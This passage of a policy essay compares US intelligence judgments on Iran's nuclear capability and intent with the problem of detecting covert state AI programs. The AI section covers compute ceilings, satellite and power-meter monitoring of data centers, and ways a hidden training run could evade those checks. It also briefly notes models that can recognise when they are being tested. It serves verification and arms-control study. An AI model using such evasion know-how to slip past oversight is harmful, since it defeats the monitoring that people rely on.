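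Senator Mark Warner asked whether she had omitted the passage because the president had spoken of an imminent threat. She replied that time was running long and she had skipped some portions. That does not explain why she replaced the 72-word prepared passage with a new 45-word sentence, which saved about ten seconds. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) noted that she did not withdraw the written finding.

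Later in the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had judged Iran an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard first answered that Iran had "maintained the intention to rebuild" its enrichment capability, according to California Insider's *Iran Regime 'Intact but Largely Degraded,' Intelligence Director Gabbard Says*. When he pressed her, she said that only the president could decide what was imminent.

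She had a point that calling a threat imminent is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. But the agencies could have left that judgment to the senators on the committee and told them how long Iran would need to build a weapon and whether its leaders had ordered one, neither of which can be determined from an intention to rebuild centrifuges.

The 2026 assessment does not address whether Iran was working on a weapon, which the 2007 estimate covered in its opening sentence. Gabbard came closest in her prepared remarks, where she wrote that the agencies were watching for early signs of what position Iran's leadership would take on authorizing a weapons program. She left that out of her speech too. The assessment's omission has affected how others summarize the record. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that, according to past assessments, Iran "has halted" its weapons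 program. By October it had changed this to "had halted" and added that the status of Iran's nuclear program was unclear.

### A new leader, judged on old evidence

Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that his views were thought to be even more hardline than his father's. US intelligence had long believed that the father was hedging: he wanted to stay at the threshold of a weapon and avoid the consequences of crossing it. The judgment that he had not reauthorized the program did not cover his successor's decisions. In a March report carried by ArcaMax, Trump administration officials said they knew little about the son's position.

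The New York Times reported on July 24 that the agencies believed Mojtaba Khamenei was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been. According to Ynet's account of the report, they thought that he saw little value in a crude bomb that would be hard to put on a missile, and that he wanted a warhead Iran could eventually make small enough for a long-range missile.

Much of the evidence for this assessment consisted of public statements and private conversations from before the war, including wiretapped communications. According to Gulf News, the officials who described the assessment said it came from interpreting that earlier material, not from intelligence gathered after he took power.

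What Mojtaba Khamenei told associates in 2024 can justify a new judgment now because his father no longer makes the decisions. But he may have spoken more boldly than he would act, since he was not responsible for the consequences at the time. The war has also changed his situation since then. It has given Iran more reason to want a deterrent, but it has also shown how well Iran's enemies can find and kill the people who would order one.

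His authority is uncertain too. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, and he has not appeared in public since. In May, US intelligence agencies believed he was helping to shape strategy but did not know how much power he held, according to a CNN report carried by Hürriyet Daily News (2026). In June he approved a memorandum with the United States in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. He also said he disagreed with the agreement "as a matter of principle". Both sides have since violated it. His approval and his disagreement are both weak evidence of whether he wants a bomb, and the disagreement could have been about other parts of the deal.

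"Far more interested than his father" is a comparison, as "less determined" was in 2007. It describes a goal, not an order, and does not indicate how quickly Iran could act. The goal might even delay a weapon, because a warhead small enough for a missile takes longer to develop than a crude device. It is unclear from public accounts which of the two the nine-month to one-year estimate covers.

The estimates of capability and intent had now changed separately. Between 2018 and early 2025, Iran's breakout time fell from at least a year to less than a week, while the agencies saw no decision to build a weapon. After June 2025 they thought Iran was further from a weapon, and by July 2026 they also thought its leader had a stronger desire for one. A single rating of "the Iranian nuclear threat" might have stayed the same throughout the second period, hiding both changes.

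Analysts should update their estimates of capability and intent separately, but one event can affect both. Gulf News reports a US assessment that Iranian factions that favor a nuclear deterrent have gained influence by arguing that only a bomb would prevent further attacks. If that is correct, the strikes that lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon also strengthened the case inside Iran for building one.

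### Fewer joint estimates

The government published the 2007 finding in an official text that gave levels of confidence and recorded a dissent. The finding about Mojtaba Khamenei came through unnamed officials, and nobody outside the government knows how confident the agencies were in it or whether any of them disagreed. The report also appeared on the day Trump met senior officials to discuss escalating the war, and The New York Times noted that such a conclusion could provide a further justification. The timing does not make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the text of the assessment.

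A joint assessment may now be harder to produce. A Reuters investigation published on 3 November 2026 found that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025. Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026) cites five current and former officials as saying that none of the council's recent assessments had focused on the Iran war. The CIA replied that it "participates fully", and an official in the Director's office said that output was close to its historical level. One intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months, according to an extract in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. If the council's work on Iran did shrink, policymakers lost some of the line-by-line argument between agencies that had produced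 the reservations in the 2007 estimate.

Three days after the Reuters report, the former CIA officer John Kiriakou claimed on a podcast that the CIA had published three National Intelligence Estimates before the war, each finding that Iran had no nuclear weapons program. Freedom Bunker's *Ex-CIA Officer Says The Agency Delivered The Same Iran Verdict Three Times* (2026) quotes him as relying partly on leaks, and he produced no document. The CIA doesn't issue such estimates on its own. The March 2025 testimony is independent of his account and is much better evidence of what the agencies believed before the war.

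In late November 2026 Trump was considering further attacks, possibly including the enrichment sites at Pickaxe Mountain, according to an NBC report cited in Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war*. The House Armed Services Committee has directed the Pentagon to report by 1 February 2027 on how American operations have affected Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. The intelligence agencies would have to judge what Iran's new leader has decided.

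## Separating capability from intent in a state AI program

Intelligence analysts would need to define a prohibited AI project before they could judge whether a state had one. The 2007 estimate gave its definition of the prohibited nuclear work in a footnote, and Iran's promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided a starting point. No general treaty specifies which AI work a state has promised not to do.

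The few existing agreements on AI between the United States and China concern military use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) refers to a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems leaders would use to order a nuclear strike. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this understanding. The two governments have also begun a dialogue on "superintelligence". The Straits Times' *US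 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected it to cover methods of testing advanced models and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to pass a resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" of these systems. Such resolutions do not bind states, and every state with nuclear weapons opposed this one or abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes. The United States voted against it. The American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

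None of these texts limits what a state may develop. Analysts would have to choose their own definition and tell readers they had done so.

### Four candidate definitions

Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through it on specialized chips and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Inference, which means using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, takes far fewer chips.

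A good definition would pick out an activity that, like nuclear warhead design, has almost no ordinary civilian counterpart. The table compares four candidates.

| Prohibited project | Is the activity distinct from civil work? | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute ceiling | Only in size; companies train commercial models the same way | Large sites, chip purchases, electricity use |
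| AI systems doing AI research beyond an agreed limit | Hardly; companies automate their own research | Very little without access to code and logs |
| AI agents that attack foreign networks without human approval | Partly; security teams use similar tools on their own networks | Attacks, once they happen; preparations, if a source reveals them |
| AI that can order a nuclear strike without human control | Yes | Almost nothing |

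A compute ceiling is the easiest limit to state, but proposals differ on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If a state secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two of the agreements would forbid it outright and the other two would require a license. Analysts with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether the state had a prohibited project or only an unlicensed one.

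*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit on training compute. This draft treaty, meant to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans, would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies had already released models that took more, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). A state could therefore break the rule by training an ordinary commercial model, so a violation would not be evidence of what the state wanted the model for.

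Limits on automated research would be harder to apply. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Analysts would also need a way to measure automation, such as the share of experiments that no person had approved, and a company could exceed a limit on automation for purely commercial reasons.

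The activity in the third definition is partly distinct from ordinary defensive work. A bank that tests its own defenses uses many of the tools that a hostile government would use, but it has no reason to rehearse on a copy of another country's power grid. An attack alone would not prove that a state was responsible, because criminals use AI too. Gabbard told senators in March 2026 that attackers had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort government, health care and other organizations.

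Giving AI control of nuclear weapons has no civilian equivalent. But two states could install the same software in their command systems, with only one requiring an officer's approval, and that difference would be very hard to detect by satellite.

So the definitions that are easiest to check are the worst at separating military from civil work. American agencies faced the same trade-off over Iran, where enrichment was easier to observe than warhead design. The third definition is probably the best of the four for a government worried about an attack. It would count large training runs toward the state's capability, as the 2007 forecasts counted declared enrichment.

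### Compute and fissile material

Training a leading AI model, like enriching uranium, is slow, expensive and dependent on equipment that few suppliers can make. TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If a state cannot get enough chips, compute will determine how soon it can build a powerful model, just as enrichment determined in 2007 how soon Iran could build a bomb.

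The parallel between uranium and computation weakens over time. A given bomb design needs the same amount of uranium every year, but developers keep getting the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years (10²⁶ divided by 36 or by 9).

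The table converts those figures into a rough equivalent of Iran's breakout time, on the assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, and that the whole site is used for a single training run.

| Training run needed | On 10,000 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (today) | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (in two years, if the requirement falls threefold a year) | 32 days | 320 days |
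| 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (in two years, if it falls sixfold a year) | 8 days | 80 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s. In this example, a project that would occupy such a site for most of a year today could run on a tenth as many chips two years later and still finish within a year. A state could therefore get much closer to a dangerous capability without buying more chips.

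Newer chips also do more work per watt. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that this efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year and that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If both trends continued for two years, a project that needs 130 megawatts today could run on 1.4 to 5.6 megawatts without taking longer.

A fixed ceiling would lose its effect in the same way. At these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁴, the strictest proposed ceiling, within about two and a half to four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too, and to let the parties change the ceiling.

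Inspectors can also compare a stock of uranium with earlier records to see whether any is missing. But a secret training run doesn't use up chips, so counting them afterward doesn't show what they were used for.

A state might also skip training by stealing another developer's weights. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government. An AI estimate should give this risk more attention than the 2007 estimate gave the chance that Iran would buy a bomb, because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may never notice.

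### From a general model to a weapon

Turning uranium into a weapon would have taken Iran months. For AI, the corresponding step may be a little more training of an existing model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit such training to 10²³ FLOP. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s could do that much in three days.

Sometimes no further training would be necessary. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities on OpenAI's risk scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. A government with authority over such a company could get those capabilities by ordering it to change who has access.

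To prepare a working cyberattack, operators would still have to study the target's network, find a way in and make sure the agent does what they want once inside. This could take weeks or months, but it requires no new factory or unusual material. An analyst who waited for clear signs of weaponization might have little time left to warn anyone.

The classification of GPT-6 Astra also suggests that a dangerous capability can appear without anyone deciding to seek it. A model that gets better at writing software and completing long tasks may also get better at breaking into networks. The case is only suggestive, because OpenAI may have deliberately trained the model on security work. But defenders need that work too, so the classification is hardly evidence that the company wanted to attack anyone.

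Iran could not have enriched uranium to 60 percent by accident, but AI developers may not know what a model can do until they test it, and even testing may not reveal it. Scher writes that the field has no good way to predict capabilities from what goes into training. It also lacks tests that work reliably on models that can recognize they are being tested.

The phrase "keeping the option open" would be less informative about AI than it was about Iran. Iran kept its option open by continuing enrichment despite sanctions, whereas a state with a leading AI company has a similar option even if its leaders have never thought about it. Their response to learning of a dangerous capability is better evidence of intent. They might restrict access to the model and warn other governments, or they might have the military copy the model to a classified network.

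### Evidence for each kind of judgment

The table sorts the main evidence by what it can support.

| Judgment | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chips, electricity, data centers, test results | Does not show who is using a site or why |
| Activity | Workload records, power readings, model evaluations, training data | Mostly requires the owner's cooperation; the same work may have several purposes |
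| Intent | Orders, budgets, military tasking, unusual secrecy | Hard to obtain, and leaders can change their minds |

The chip supply gives a rough upper limit on hidden capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think analysts could trace many of the others too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That limit is loose, because a million H100-equivalents could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Analysts may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, although it had looked only for large facilities.

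Analysts find data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but may occupy only 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and looks like any building with ordinary air conditioning.

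In the one open study behind the 10-megawatt figure, an automated classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study included no sites that their owners were trying to hide. A study for the Federation of American Scientists, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, sensibly treats imagery as one method among several.

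Electricity records are of limited help. Ten megawatts of constant demand is noticeable, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply a very large data center.

Even a complete description of a building doesn't show what happens inside it. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website that "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. AI companies often rent computing power from other firms, and some of these arrangements are secret.

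Power readings taken inside a data center can show more. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation with all the chips in step, so electricity use rises and falls at a regular pace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when the operator claims to be running only inference. The method withstood many attempts at concealment and, over a long training run, caught most of the disguised cases within a day. Only varying the actual amount of work in each cycle weakened it.

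This method would be valuable under an agreement because it could expose a false declaration without inspectors having to read the company's code. But the operator has to let someone install the meter, so the method cannot find an undeclared site. It also distinguishes only training from inference, so it would classify a cyberattack by a finished model as inference. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that neither total FLOP nor the share of computing spent on training reveals much about whether a state is complying.

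Inspectors with more access could rerun a sample of declared workloads to see whether they produce the declared results, and could examine the training data. Recordings of practice attacks on a copy of a foreign network would be much better evidence of a project's purpose than the project's size. Scher says that methods for proving a developer used the data it shows to inspectors still need work.

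He also proposes testing released models for improvements that declared research and training cannot explain. Such a gain would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that a secret project exists, because nobody can yet accurately estimate how much improvement the declared work should have produced. The method also fails if the state keeps its best model secret.

Evidence of intent must come mostly from documents and people. An order assigning a model to a military unit would be strong evidence, though analysts would have to test it for deception, as they did with the Iranian intercepts. A budget shows what a government planned to do. Secrecy is the weakest of these signs because companies routinely hide data centers and research from competitors.

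Official statements on AI have so far focused on capability. Gabbard told senators that China was "the most capable competitor" in AI, a judgment that does not mention a particular project or a decision to start one. She was more precise about Iran's missiles, saying that existing technology could help Iran begin developing an intercontinental missile before 2035 "should Tehran attempt to pursue that capability". An AI estimate could use the same conditional wording to describe a capability without implying that a government had decided to use it.

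### Would anyone notice a covert project?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, and a covert team might eventually need a large site. Scher reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so researchers need big clusters to find out which ones work. If inspectors monitored all the largest clusters, the team would have to either build another one secretly or use a monitored one. If it used a monitored cluster, an inspector reviewing the code might notice an undeclared method.

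Building a data center also leaves traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Photographs, news reports and social media posts could then help inspectors decide where to look. The paper also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which would make this search harder.

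Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects, partly because only some tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

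The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations despite its extreme secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). This shows how hard it is to keep a huge workforce quiet. But the US government was investigating leaks of its own secret, so the investigations don't show that foreign governments would have learned of the project.

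The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of people involved. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 0.2 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 percent with 500 people and about 10 percent with 50. If AI systems take over much of the research, a future project may need even fewer people, and there might be no official who could be overheard complaining, as one was in Iran.

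Much AI research needs only a few chips, so it would be easier to disperse than the weapons research that Iran planned to move to universities in 2003. An agency could also know about a data center but mistake its purpose, as happened with the tunnel at Parchin.

Outsiders would probably eventually discover a project with 100,000 H100s and hundreds of staff, but they could easily miss one with 1,000 chips and a few dozen people. The evidence is poor for projects between these sizes, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

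### The case for limiting capability

If outsiders cannot verify intent and the last step to a weapon might take only days, a government may prefer to limit what others can do. The 2015 nuclear deal did this by capping Iran's uranium, whatever its leaders intended.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would apply a similar approach to AI. States would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and developers would need approval for training above 10²² FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. They could pass 10²² in less than three weeks, so small unmonitored clusters could still do some training that would need approval.

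Scher and colleagues mainly fear that nobody could control an AI far more capable than humans, so a well-meaning developer could cause as great a disaster as a hostile one. Readers who do not share this fear can still accept the same limits on the narrower ground that a leader can reverse a peaceful intention overnight, while assembling thousands of chips takes much longer.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the last problem could get worse as verification improves, because better monitoring can reveal strategic secrets along with violations. If the parties limit access to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents can cite it to demand more monitoring. Uranium inspectors also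 have to protect secrets, but an enrichment measurement reveals much less than a company's training code.

Capability limits also depend on finding the chips. The cap on Iran's uranium did not need to change every year, but a compute cap would have to fall three- to sixfold a year to keep a given capability equally far away, unless the treaty also slowed research. As the cap fell, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they will monitor only the compute that governments choose to show them. Tracking new chips from the factory would limit how many could disappear in the future, but it would not locate those already missing.

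There is little prospect of such a treaty soon. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check compliance, so better detection might make governments more willing to sign one. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other state's cooperation. Agencies need such methods now to write a useful estimate, and would also need them to find hidden sites under a treaty.

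### A sample estimate

Norvania is an invented country whose companies have 60,000 H100-equivalents at three known sites. Another 8,000 that the country imported are missing. Foreign testers have found that a Norvanian company's general-purpose model can break into practice networks without human help. An engineer who left the country in May 2026 reported that a defense ministry unit of about 40 people was adapting the model for attacks. Purchase records obtained separately show that the unit had ordered a replica of a neighbor's power-grid controls. No source has reported an order to attack.

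An estimate based on this evidence could begin with the following scope footnote:

> We define a "prohibited AI project" as an organized, government-directed effort to build or adapt AI agents that attack foreign networks without a person approving each target. The officials who requested this estimate chose the definition, and no treaty binding Norvania forbids the work. The definition excludes general model training and tests on Norvania's own networks, whatever their purpose, but we consider both when we judge capability. We do not assume that Norvania intends to attack anyone. Our information ends on 31 October 2026.

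The footnote sets no compute ceiling, so it will not become outdated as training gets cheaper. It also requires an "organized effort", which the 2007 footnote did not, so one researcher working alone would not count as a project. The fourth judgment below covers warning time rather than the option Norvania is keeping open, because any country with such a model would have that option.

| Judgment | Confidence | Finding that would change it |
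|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** Norvania probably could have a working attack agent within three months of deciding to complete one. | Moderate | Realistic tests in which the model repeatedly fails against defended networks would lengthen the estimate; theft of a stronger foreign model could shorten it. |
| **Activity:** A defense ministry unit was working on a prohibited AI project in spring 2026. We do not know whether the work has continued since May. | High | Workload records showing that the unit used the model and the replica only to develop defenses, with a person approving every action. |
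| **Intent:** Norvania's leaders probably have not ordered an attack. We do not know whether they intend to order one later. | Low | An authenticated order giving the unit foreign targets and a date, or transferring the agent to an operational command. |
| **Warning:** We probably would not learn of a decision to complete the agent before it was ready, particularly if the unit used the missing chips. | Moderate | A new source inside the unit with regular access to its orders, or discovery of all the missing chips in ordinary commercial use. |
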